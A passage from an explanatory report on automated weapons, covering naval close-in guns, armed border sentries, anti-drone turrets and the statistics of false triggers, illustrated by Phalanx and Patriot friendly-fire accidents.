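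### SeaRAM, Goalkeeper and their rivals

SeaRAM keeps Phalanx's sensors but replaces the gun with a launcher for eleven RAM interceptors. These reach further than bullets and steer themselves towards the target, but they can run out quickly. The US Navy put SeaRAM on four destroyers alongside a Phalanx, according to DSIAC's *Up Close and Personal* (2018). The Phalanx gives the crew a second chance if the missiles fail.

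The Dutch Goalkeeper resembles Phalanx but fires heavier 30 mm rounds. The Netherlands, Portugal and South Korea have used it. According to Asian Military Review's *Close Protection* (2017), Thales, which maintains Goalkeeper, had to adapt it to defend against swarms of small boats as well as missiles, and was also improving its cameras and software. The Millennium Gun, whose first buyer was Denmark, needs fewer shots because its shells burst into many small pieces in front of the target.

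Russian designers use 30 mm guns too. The AK-630M relies on a radar mounted elsewhere on the ship, while Kashtan puts guns and missiles on one mount, so it does the jobs of both Phalanx and SeaRAM. China has the seven-barrelled Type 730 and eleven-barrelled Type 1130 guns, and a short-range missile launcher, the HQ-10, that resembles RAM. Much less public detail is available about how Russian and Chinese crews use the automatic modes, which matter more to this subject than the number of barrels.

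### What the combat record shows

At about 11:30 pm local time on 30 January 2024, the Houthis in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region, announced that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot it down but did not name the weapon. Four officials told CNN that the missile had come within a mile of the ship and that Phalanx had destroyed it. According to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, and no ship had previously needed Phalanx in the campaign, which began in late 2023.

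Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, reports that Houthi cruise missiles fly at around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, the missile was about six seconds from hitting the Gravely when the ship intercepted it.

The public evidence does not settle whether the gun was in automatic mode, so it is not clear that a machine saved the ship when people were too slow. A missile at that speed takes about 48 seconds to travel from Phalanx's usual detection distance to the point where the gun opens fire, and an operator in manual mode could have approved the shot in that time. Automatic fire is more likely if the radar found the missile late, and late detection might also explain why nothing hit it further out. A senior official who confirmed the use of Phalanx to Military Times (2024) declined to say why the ship's other weapons had not stopped the missile.

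The episode was also unusual. By then, destroyers off Yemen had fought more than 40 engagements since October, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024). A Houthi weapon had come within range of a warship's guns only once before, on 9 January, when the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down seven drones in a day, The Maritime Executive reported. Warships mostly used longer-range missiles, generally at distances that left the crew time to decide.

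The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 produced many more interceptions. USS Spruance destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on its deployment, according to Bahtic (2026) in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*. USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. fought off scores of missiles and drones, according to Hlad (2026) in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*. There appears to be no public record of a Phalanx engagement in that war, or of which interceptions were automatic, but this proves little because navies seldom publish such details. Iran claimed to have hit two American destroyers in September, which the US military denied, according to Naval Today's *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026).

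In June, US forces shot down Iranian drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz and then retaliated by striking radar sites on the Iranian coast, according to *US strikes Iranian sites after Iran launches drones, in latest Gulf flare-up* (Elimam, Choukeir and Stewart, 2026). Nothing suggests that software ordered the retaliation.

Phalanx may have seen more combat on land than at sea. The US Army sent a trailer-mounted version to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from rockets and mortars. NavWeaps cites a claim by Raytheon, the manufacturer, that it had defeated 105 attacks. The Army's rounds destroy themselves in the air so they don't fall on friendly troops. At sea, Phalanx rounds fly on for up to 5.5 km, which is usually harmless but endangers any ships nearby.

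### Drones, small boats and large attacks

Simple rules have worked tolerably well against missiles, mainly because almost nothing civilian flies five metres above the sea at 300 metres per second. A gun that selects targets only by course and speed will rarely select an innocent one.

A crew has time to look at slower weapons before they arrive. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second takes six minutes to cover 10 nautical miles, the usual distance at which Phalanx detects targets, and a boat at 40 knots takes three minutes to cover two nautical miles. But at those speeds, the crew can no longer use course and speed to tell a drone from a light aircraft, or an attack boat from a fishing boat whose skipper wants to pass close by.

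Small boats have long been a threat to ships. In the 1980s Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked shipping in the Gulf from speedboats with machine guns and rocket launchers, and in October 2000 al-Qaeda killed 17 sailors in a bomb attack on USS Cole in the port of Aden. Asian Military Review quotes a Raytheon director who says the Cole attack is widely believed to have led the Navy to give all its Phalanx guns a surface mode, for use against boats and slow aircraft. This version has a thermal camera that lets an operator look at the target. The Navy training text mentions automatic engagement only of anti-ship missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft. Limiting it to these targets is sensible, because they can approach too fast for an operator to check the camera image.

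Uncrewed boats have made the threat much larger. Ukrainian ones hit more than 100 Russian vessels in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov over the summer of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine wins first reported naval drone‑on‑drone battle in the Black Sea*. They sit low in the water and resemble ordinary small craft on radar. The AI vessel detection that Naval Today reports for five American destroyers might help distinguish them, but recognising a type of boat doesn't reveal who is steering it or why.

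The other difficulty is that a large attack can use up a ship's ammunition. Phalanx carries enough for about ten targets if it fires at each for two seconds, and reloading the oldest version takes 10 to 30 minutes, according to NavWeaps. An attacker can send cheap drones first to empty the magazine. The naval analyst Eric Wertheim, whom DSIAC quotes, pointed out that adversaries can build attacking missiles for less than it costs to build the interceptors, so in theory a ship eventually has to leave the fight to rearm. The US Navy has tested a laser aboard USS Ponce that used Phalanx's radar and could keep firing as long as it had power, but a laser would not help identify the target.

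The argument for automatic fire against a fast missile is that nobody could decide in time. A person would have time to decide about any one of forty slow drones, but not about all of them. A captain may therefore come under pressure to switch to Auto-Special just when the radar screen is full of objects that could be civilian. Doctrine statements partly solve this problem, because the captain can let Aegis fire without approval at anything that flies like a cruise missile and require a person to approve shots at boats and slow aircraft. This works as long as the people approving the shots can keep up, and a competent attacker will try to overwhelm them.

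### Uncrewed vessels

A ship with nobody aboard has weaker grounds for firing automatically. A captain who lets a destroyer's gun fire automatically at doubtful targets is weighing a possible mistake against the lives of several hundred sailors. On an uncrewed boat, only the boat is at risk, and many are cheap enough to lose, though larger ones that carry missiles or secret equipment are worth more. Whether an uncrewed vessel has a legal right of self-defence is a separate question.

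Some sea drones already carry defences. The Ukrainian Navy's Sargan-3000 can carry a machine gun or an air-defence system that uses Sidewinder or Soviet-designed Archer missiles, and another version has electronic warfare equipment (Sutton, *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*, 2026). In principle, a person can operate all of these by radio. The United States first used sea drones in combat in July 2026, but it used them to attack an Iranian naval base (CBS News, *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time*, 2026).

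The radio link is the weak point, because if an enemy jams it, the boat must either hold its fire or let software decide. A 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article argued that uncrewed vessels would have to work for longer without radio in a major war, and would therefore need to classify threats on board. The link can also be lost if the controlling ship sinks. The US Navy first sent an uncrewed vessel to sea with a carrier strike group in October 2026, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the problem of what happens to such vessels after a sinking.

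On 12 September 2026 the Ukrainian Navy announced that a Sargan-3000 uncrewed boat had sunk a Russian one in the Black Sea, and released video of the fight. Sutton calls it the first time one uncrewed boat has destroyed another in combat. Some headlines made the fight sound automated. *Ukraine's Sargan-3000 turned a remote weapon turret into the key weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026) had a web headline about "two autonomous naval drones", and *Украинский дрон одержал победу* (24 Канал, 2026) described an "automatic turret".

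The equipment, however, suggests that a person controlled the gun. Sutton identifies it as a Kongsberg Protector, a remote weapon station with a 12.7 mm machine gun. An operator normally aims and fires this kind of mount from a distance, through a camera. Some versions help with aiming by keeping the gun on a target the operator has picked. Sutton adds that Russian boats usually attack together with aerial drones, which relay the boats' radio signals and help with control, so the losing boat may well have had a human pilot too.

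It is also unclear whether the Sargan was defending itself. Sutton writes that it intercepted the Russian boat using information from Ukrainian military intelligence, which suggests that people had sent it to look for one. Warsight's *The first USV duel* (2026) gives a one-sided account based on Ukrainian reports, and it leaves open whether the video shows an unplanned clash.

The duel is good evidence that an uncrewed boat can hold a gun steady enough to sink a small, fast target, an ability useful for protecting harbours and larger ships. It is very weak evidence of autonomy, because an operator ashore with a camera feed and a trigger could have done everything the Ukrainian Navy reported.

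## Armed sensors and automatic barriers at land borders

An armed border sensor is a machine gun connected to cameras and software that watch a strip of ground for people. It resembles a small ship's close-in gun but is much rarer. In 2017 SIPRI found only three models, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea and Sentry Tech from Israel. Armies wanted them mainly to guard borders with fewer soldiers. Guarding the 250 km demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas takes thousands of people, and South Korea has fewer young men to conscript each year. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to roughly 450,000.

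### How an armed sensor works

The weapon scans with ordinary and thermal cameras until something moves. Its software then uses the object's heat and movement to judge whether it is a person. With the SGR-A1, an operator challenges the intruder through the gun's audio equipment, while the Super aEgis II can issue the challenge itself. After that, the gun either waits for an operator to fire it or fires without one. The challenge most clearly separates these weapons from landmines and from the self-firing devices on East Germany's border fence, because it gives the person a chance to stop. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender.

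A border guard usually has time to do all this. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) gives the SGR-A1 a detection range of two miles by day and one mile at night, and its machine gun a range of 800 metres. Someone walking towards it at 5 km/h would therefore be in view for about 29 minutes before coming within range by day, and about ten minutes at night. Even a person running at 5 metres per second would take eight minutes by day and nearly three at night. Hills and trees shorten these times, sometimes by a lot. Still, on open ground an operator can look at the picture, speak to the person, wait for an answer and ask a superior. A fast missile leaves a ship's crew 15 seconds, which is too short for any of these steps.

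Velez-Green's case for automatic fire depends more on the number of attackers than on speed. One operator may watch several guns and could be overwhelmed if attackers crossed at many points together. He also mentions snipers, who may escape in the time it takes a person to approve a shot. Both are reasonable arguments for an automatic mode during an invasion, but they don't support leaving it on in peacetime, when most alarms involve one or two people.

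### The SGR-A1

South Korea unveiled the SGR-A1 in September 2006. The Commerce Ministry said the robot could sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or fire a machine gun, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. Engadget's *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (2006) reported that the government was expected to buy 1,000 at $200,000 each for the northern border, the coast and military airfields.

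There is no sign that it bought anything like that number. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* predicted that the guns would be in place by the end of 2007, but much of that article came from Samsung's marketing. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) says that a year-long test ended in autumn 2007 and that South Korea then halted its plans because the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean soldiers trying to cross. StrategyPage is a weak source, but its account fits later reports. Army Technology, citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the army was still running trials in 2010, at a guard post on the southern side of the buffer zone. The Firearm Blog put the number of robots that year at two.

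The Firearm Blog also wrote that the two robots could shoot at perceived threats without human intervention. Velez-Green notes that a report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news outlets described the SGR-A1 as having an automatic firing function.

The manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, denied it in 2010, when its spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". The company had told Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2013 it was still saying that a human in a remote bunker must decide whether to fire, according to TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*. Human Rights Watch (2012) also described a gun that fires "if a human grants the command". This gives the company's account some support,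 because the organisation was warning against fully autonomous weapons at the time and had no motive to understate this one's autonomy.

The evidence against the denial is weaker than the list of names suggests. Velez-Green relies partly on a 2007 remark by the head of the Samsung team, Myung Ho Yoo, that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". He takes "should" to imply that the robot could make it, which is a lot to infer from one word. Samsung Techwin obtained a US patent for an "automatic shooting mechanism and robot", but the patent doesn't show that the company built the mechanism into this gun. Velez-Green also argues that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to an automatic function, given the bad press. That may be true, but the same argument could be used to dismiss any denial. He concedes that no outsider can be sure.

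The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. As with Trophy, automatic fire would have taken little extra engineering, so a prototype could easily have had an automatic mode that the army never used. A person most likely controlled the guns in the 2010 trial, even if the software could have fired them automatically.

Their later history is also unclear. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several were reportedly operational. SIPRI wrote in 2017 that South Korea had already retired the model and had never fielded it inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids such weapons there. It adds that the army tried the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq. The guard post in the 2010 trial may have stood just outside the zone, which would resolve part of the contradiction. StrategyPage's *Korea* (2026), however, says that South Korea installed unmanned towers with sensors and machine guns along the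 DMZ in 2010. There appears to be no public record of an SGR-A1 shooting at an intruder.

### Super aEgis II

DoDAAM, another South Korean company, completed the Super aEgis II in 2010. It has a heavier, 12.7 mm machine gun and can supposedly lock on to a person 3 km away in daylight. DoDAAM originally intended it to detect people, warn them and shoot them by itself. According to SIPRI, prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then offered three modes. In one, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then fires it by hand. In another, an operator supervises the gun, and in the last it works unsupervised.

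DoDAAM is unusual in openly offering an automatic mode for a weapon that shoots people. StrategyPage (2020) reports that the company and the South Korean military tested this mode extensively and that the sensors detected people at long range, but that it is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone in that mode. No independent test results seem to be public, so claims that it is reliable as an automatic weapon rest on marketing.

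DoDAAM said that all its customers had set the gun to require the password, according to a 2015 BBC feature cited by SIPRI. The reported foreign customers are Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use it at air bases and other important sites. StrategyPage reports that the company can modify most of the safety features if a customer asks. If that is right, a buyer who chose the safeguards could later have them removed, and outsiders would probably not find out.

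DoDAAM's gun can reportedly also sense explosives under a person's clothes, and the company was working on software to tell friend from foe by their uniforms. There is good reason to doubt both claims. A thermal camera may show a cold bulge under a jacket, but a parcel of food would look much the same. Software that recognises uniforms would at best identify the uniform, not which side the wearer is on.

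### Israel's gun towers around Gaza

After withdrawing from Gaza in 2005, Israel wanted to guard the border fence without sending patrols into ambushes. Rafael, the maker of the Trophy tank defence, supplied machine guns that soldiers could fire remotely. It sold them as Sentry Tech, and the army's name for them translates as "See-Shoot".

The first reports on Israel's planned Gaza border system describe sensors that automatically found intruders and showed them to an operator, with a person approving each shot. In *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (Opall-Rome, 2007), the operator pushes a button once someone has verified and authorised the target. Some of the wording in both articles made the whole system sound automatic. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) described sensors that "would shoot anything" entering a 60 km stretch of border, and Opall-Rome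 wrote of "automated kill zones".

Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* reports that the guns sat in pillboxes behind folding shields and were connected to their operators by fibre-optic cable. They were part of a $780 million command network. A 12.7 mm gun could control a strip 1 to 1.5 km deep, though Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes lighter 7.62 mm guns on towers. The plan also included returning fire at snipers and rocket crews on the Gaza side.

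Defense Industry Daily wrote that the guns required a human to fire them "for now", which hinted that they might later fire automatically. Nothing public suggests that they ever did. Accounts from 2023 still describe soldiers, many of them young women doing their military service, watching the screens and firing by remote control.

However, human approval is a weaker safeguard when the rules for opening fire are permissive. A senior Israeli official told Defense News in 2007 that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence". If an army treats everyone in a strip of land as a legitimate target, the operator has much less to decide, and in the extreme case does little more than confirm that the sensor has found a person.

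### How the towers failed on 7 October 2023

Hamas and its allies disabled much of this system early in their attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Page (2025), in *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023*, reconstructs the sequence from video and press reports. About 2,500 rockets fell in roughly the first 20 minutes. Small commercial drones dropped explosives on observation and communication towers, disabling some sensors and remote guns, while snipers shot at the cameras. Footage suggests that the attackers used more than 100 small drones. Such drones cost as little as $6,500 online, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), and the fence had cost about $1 billion.

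Few soldiers were stationed behind the guns. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, citing officials who spoke to the New York Times, reports that the army had moved troops to the West Bank and relied on the barrier to do much of the guarding. One lookout said the army had prepared for perhaps 20 armed intruders to get through the fence. More than 1,500 got through, at about 30 places. The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* defends the fence, arguing that it was meant to mark the border, delay intruders and give warning, and that the army's mistake was to start treating it as impassable.

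Automatic fire would have helped only where the gun and its camera still worked. A gun that needed no operator could have kept shooting after its communications tower went down or its lookout ran for shelter, but drones and snipers were also destroying the cameras and guns. These were easy targets because their towers never moved and the attackers had had years to study them.

One gun at the Yiftach outpost survived. Isabella Sanger, a lookout, told Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* that when she arrived to help, colleagues said all five See-Shoot systems were down. She found one camera still working, fired a test round, got clearance and opened fire. She missed at first. Another lookout advised her to wait until the attackers reached the fence, and she did so and killed them.

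Those attackers had tried to escape in a stolen Israeli Humvee. Software that judged the vehicle by its shape would have classed it as friendly. Another lookout, Hila Avraham, recalled seeing armed men on Humvees on her screen and, later, civilians from Gaza looting. A gun set to fire at anyone inside the fence would have fired at both groups. Sanger and Avraham could tell them apart because they could see rifles and knew what had happened that morning.

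### Drone walls and anti-drone turrets

Newer border projects mostly aim at drones. In May 2024 Norway, Finland, the Baltic states and Poland announced a "drone wall" along their borders with Russia and Belarus. Despite the name, the plan was for a network of sensors, jammers and weapons, and such a network always has gaps. The European Commission turned down a joint Estonian and Lithuanian funding request in 2025, and the project gained urgency only after about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland that September. Allied fighter jets shot some of them down, at a cost far higher than that of the drones.

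A month later the Commission included a European Drone Defence Initiative in its defence roadmap and said it wanted the system fully working by the end of 2027. The initiative goes well beyond a wall, because it covers precision strikes on ground targets as well as detecting and stopping drones. If a crew in Belarus launched a drone into Poland, hitting the crew would mean returning fire into another country, not just intercepting the drone over Polish territory. National forces will operate the weapons, so each government will set its own rules on who may fire.

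Ukraine has the most pressing reason to automate, because Russia sends large numbers of Shahed attack drones at its cities and Ukraine needs its soldiers elsewhere. Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian machine-gun turret designed to shoot down these drones. Its promoters said in 2025 that a prototype had shot down four Shaheds, and that the software finds, tracks and fires at drones with almost no human involvement. The turret may well be this autonomous, since current software can aim at a slow drone on a fairly straight course. But for now the claim of autonomy counts as marketing, because it came from a campaign to raise money for more turrets.

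American companies tend to advertise the opposite. The US Marine Corps has chosen the Bullfrog turret, which detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then presents them to an operator for approval. According to TechSpot, it also appears capable of targeting people on the ground. The gun and aiming software would be largely the same, so an anti-drone turret differs from an armed border sensor mostly in what it is allowed to recognise and fire at.

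Israel's recent plans respond largely to fibre-optic drones, which Hezbollah has used in southern Lebanon. The pilot steers such a drone through a thin cable that unspools behind it. Because there is no radio control signal to detect or jam, a defender has to find the drone by other means and then physically stop it. In June 2026 Israel ordered hundreds of radars, which carry no weapons, for the Lebanese border, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry orders Magos drone detection radar systems*.

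| Project | Date | Scale | Target | Who decides to fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Drone Defence Initiative | Roadmap of October 2025 | Several states; first capability due by the end of 2026 | Drones and some ground targets | National forces |
| SAN, Poland | Contract of January 2026 | 18 batteries, about 15 billion złoty | Drones | Not clear in public |
| Sky Sentinel, Ukraine | Publicised in 2025 | About $150,000 a turret | Shahed-type drones | Software, according to its promoters |
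| Bullfrog, United States | Prototype stage | $6.2 million contract | Drones | An operator, according to the maker |
| Radars on the Lebanese border | Ordered in June 2026 | Hundreds | Fibre-optic drones | Nobody, as they carry no weapon |
| Gaza fence upgrade | Began in autumn 2026 | 64 km | Intruders and low-flying drones | Not clear in public |
| Israel's eastern wall | Under construction in 2026 | About 400 km | Intruders and drones | Not clear in public |

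The eastern wall will run mostly along the border with Jordan. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu promised that it would have anti-drone defences when he visited it in October, but gave no details, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu visits new border wall section, touts anti-drone capabilities*. The visit came less than two weeks before an election. The army is also reopening guard posts on the same border that it left decades ago, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF dusts off decades-old posts along Jordan border to battle threats* (2026). The reopened posts probably reveal more about Israel's response to the 2023 attack than the promised defences do. The Gaza upgrade likewise includes stronger gates and secured openings through which troops can move quickly, and the published plans do not mention automatic fire at people.

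South Korea's current plans are less clear. A June 2026 StrategyPage report on AI and drones along the DMZ gives no firm sign of a gun that would fire by itself. Because conscripts are in short supply, the army will keep turning to surveillance machines, and each remaining soldier may have to supervise more of them.

Mistakenly shooting down a drone usually does less harm than mistakenly shooting a person. A drone near a border may belong to a smuggler or a hobbyist, and shooting down the wrong one destroys a machine. The main danger to people is from the bullets, which may land across the border.

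### What a sensor can tell about a person

Simple rules work at sea because hardly anything harmless behaves like an anti-ship missile, but no such rule can identify an attacker on foot. A soldier, a smuggler, a refugee, a defector and a farmer looking for lost livestock all appear on a thermal camera as a warm upright shape moving at walking pace. A better camera may reveal a rifle, but a smuggler may carry one for protection, and an attacker may hide one.

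Suppose 1,000 people come near a fence in a year and ten of them are armed attackers. If the gun fired at every person its sensor detected, 99 out of 100 of those people would not be attackers. Even a sensor that never mistook an animal for a person would not change that figure, because the system would still treat every person as an attacker.

The best reply is that such guns should be placed only where no innocent person could be. Velez-Green argues that the DMZ is such a place, since it is heavily fortified and most North Korean refugees leave through China. He says that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human there as an enemy. The DMZ is surely a better candidate than the US–Mexican border, which he rules out. But South Korean farmers live in Daeseong-dong, inside the southern half of the zone, and in August 2024 a North Korean soldier defected by walking across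 the eastern end of the border.

Even an enemy soldier who crosses a border may not be attacking. In June 2024 about 20 North Korean soldiers, many carrying pickaxes and other tools, crossed the line in the middle of the DMZ. South Korean troops broadcast warnings and fired warning shots, and the soldiers went back. South Korea's military concluded that they had probably crossed by accident, in an area with thick undergrowth. A gun set to fire at any person it detected might have killed a work party and started a much larger fight.

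People can get this wrong too. Page reports that before the 2023 attack some of the assailants approached the Gaza fence disguised as farmers, to check whether Israeli patrols were nearby. An operator watching them would have had good reason to hold fire, and software trained to recognise farmers would probably have held fire too, but a patrol could have gone out and questioned them.

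## False triggers: how a defence comes to fire at the wrong thing

A false trigger is an automatic response to something that was not an attack, or one directed at the wrong object. The opposite mistake is missing an attack, as when an operator holds fire because the attacker has dressed as a farmer. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, because a setting that lets fewer attackers through also makes the weapon more likely to fire at something harmless.

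False triggers have four main causes. The software may misclassify a harmless object, for instance by taking a descending jet for a missile. It may get no identification from a friendly aircraft because the transponder has failed or nobody has loaded the right codes. It may correctly detect a real target, but the bullets hit something else. Or someone may deceive it with a decoy or a false signal. Accidents often involve more than one of these causes, along with a decision somebody made hours earlier.

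### Why an accurate system can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a system catches 99 per cent of attacks and misreads only one harmless track in 10,000 as an attack. That sounds excellent, but how often its alarms are real depends on how many of the objects around it are attacking. If p is the share of tracks that are attacks,

share of alarms that are real = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p))

| Out of 10 million tracks | If 1 in 100,000 is an attack | If 1 in 10 is an attack |
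| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacks the system catches | 99 | 990,000 |
| Harmless tracks it misreads | 1,000 | 900 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 99.9% |

The radar and the software are the same in both columns. The lower rate of attack is closer to what a ship faces on peacetime patrol near busy air routes, and the higher rate is closer to what a fleet faces under a missile raid in waters that civilians have left. A crew's choice of when to switch a system to automatic therefore matters as much as the system's accuracy. Even if the designers cut misreadings tenfold, to one in 100,000, about half of the peacetime alarms would still be false.

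The calculation assumes that each track is independent, so it slightly overstates the risk of a false trigger. The same airliner may fly the same route every evening, and a crew that tests its settings against real traffic can find out whether the system mistakes it for a threat before enabling automatic fire. Such tests are much less useful for rare events, such as a jet with a dead transponder.

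### How sure a system should be before it fires

Let p now be the probability that one particular track is an attack, Cf the cost of a wrong shot and Cm the cost of a missed attack. Firing carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cf, since the shot is a mistake whenever the track is harmless. Holding fire carries an expected cost of p × Cm. Firing is the better choice when p × Cm is greater than (1 − p) × Cf, which rearranges to

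p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

A wrong shot from a destroyer on peacetime patrol could bring down an airliner with 200 people aboard, the kind of mistake the crew of USS Vincennes made in 1988. Failing to fire at a real missile might kill 40 sailors, roughly the toll on USS Stark. If only lives count, the system should fire only when the probability that the target is a missile is at least 200/240, or about 83 per cent. In a war zone that airliners avoid, a wrong shot may be most likely to hit a friendly jet with a crew of two, which lowers the threshold to 2/42, or about 5 per cent.

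Other consequences increase the difference between peacetime and wartime. A wrong shot can start a war if one has not already begun. In wartime, a missile that the defence fails to stop may also sink the ship that was protecting a carrier or a convoy, and more missiles may be on their way.

The formula assumes that firing always stops a real attack. If the interceptor works only half the time, firing saves only half of Cm on average, and the thresholds in the example rise to 91 and 9 per cent. The formula also assumes that the crew must fire immediately or not at all. That is nearly true for a fast missile, but a crew with a minute to decide can spend half of it gathering more evidence, which is often better than either firing at once or deciding not to fire. Engineers can estimate p, but they can't calculate how much an airliner is worth relative to a frigate. A government that values its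 own sailors' lives above those of strangers will choose a lower threshold.

Crews sometimes face decisions close to the threshold for firing. In 1988 US warships escorting a convoy saw a Silkworm anti-ship missile coming. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship* reports that one officer, named Smith, was within a minute or so of firing a missile at it and had set the Phalanx gun to fire automatically if it came near. Another officer said that firing would have been correct, but that the ships were not incorrect to hold fire. His verdict makes more sense than it may seem to, because at the threshold firing and holding fire have the same expected harm.

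Waiting can also be dangerous. On the Stark, the crew did not put the Phalanx in standby until about 9:08 pm, as the Iraqi pilot was launching his second Exocet, according to a U.S. Naval Institute account. In June 2025 the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner had to use its deck gun against a drone off Israel because the drone was already too close for the ship's missiles, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026).

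### Three accidents with Phalanx

In October 1989 the cargo ship USS El Paso and the assault ship USS Iwo Jima were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Rounds or fragments from El Paso's Phalanx struck Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring another sailor.

The usual account is that the gun hit its target drone, then fired again at the wreck as it fell towards the sea, because it still counted as a threat. If so, the gun found and tracked the right object, and the second burst was automatic. People had armed the gun and arranged the exercise, including the other ship's position. News reports from that week did not give the gun's mode, so this reconstruction is plausible but not certain. Better rules for recognising a missile would not have prevented the accident. Preventing it would have required information about what lay beyond the target, which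 changes constantly in a formation of moving ships.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri's crew launched chaff, and Jarrett's Phalanx fired a short burst at it. Missouri's executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. All but one bounced off, and the other went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth without hurting anyone. GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon account, says this happened during the engagement in which a British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile.

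According to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, however, Jarrett's gun did not fire during the Silkworm attack, which took place before dawn and out of the gun's range. It fired that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke on the coast, took it for a missile launch and warned the other ships. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up.

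TWZ's version is probably the better one, because it is more detailed and explains why the gun did not fire in the morning. If it is right, there was no missile when the gun fired. People raised a false alarm and launched the chaff, and the gun, which its crew had set to automatic, fired at it. Neither version explains why the gun fired at drifting chaff, which moves at about the speed of the wind, far slower than a missile, and should have failed the gun's speed test. GulfLINK calls the firing a malfunction but does not explain it.

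The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder on 4 June 1996, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The jet was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx guns to practise on. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that one of the guns hit the jet itself and set its engines on fire. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

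The jet was flying at 340 knots, or 175 metres per second. American officials said the target was 2.5 miles behind it, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long. At 2.5 miles, the target would have reached any given point 23 seconds after the jet, so the crew would have had time to let the jet go by. At 100 metres, the gap would have been about half a second, and the exercise would have depended on the radar picking the target rather than the jet.

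Officials first blamed a mechanical fault and later human error, probably an order to fire before the jet towing the target had flown clear. Aiming was automatic, as always with Phalanx, but people put a crewed aircraft in front of a live gun and gave the order to engage. A towed target and the aircraft towing it have nearly the same course and speed. The thermal camera on later versions lets an operator tell them apart.

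### Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot missile batteries had a far larger and much better documented false-trigger problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But in the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, which the board rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

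About 60 batteries were monitoring the sky, with millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and they shot down two. If there were two million such chances, the error rate was one in a million, a hundredth of the rate for the imaginary system in the table. Yet *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts only eleven engagements in all, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the 1970s.

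One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been an attack, and a missed missile could have destroyed a city. Both facts justified a very low threshold for firing. Patriot applied the same logic in lower, crowded airspace, where most objects are friendly and a wrong shot can kill a pilot.

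#### The Tornado

In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer classed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The descending jet met the criteria for that class, which were very broad because they covered the many such missiles in use around the world. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had.

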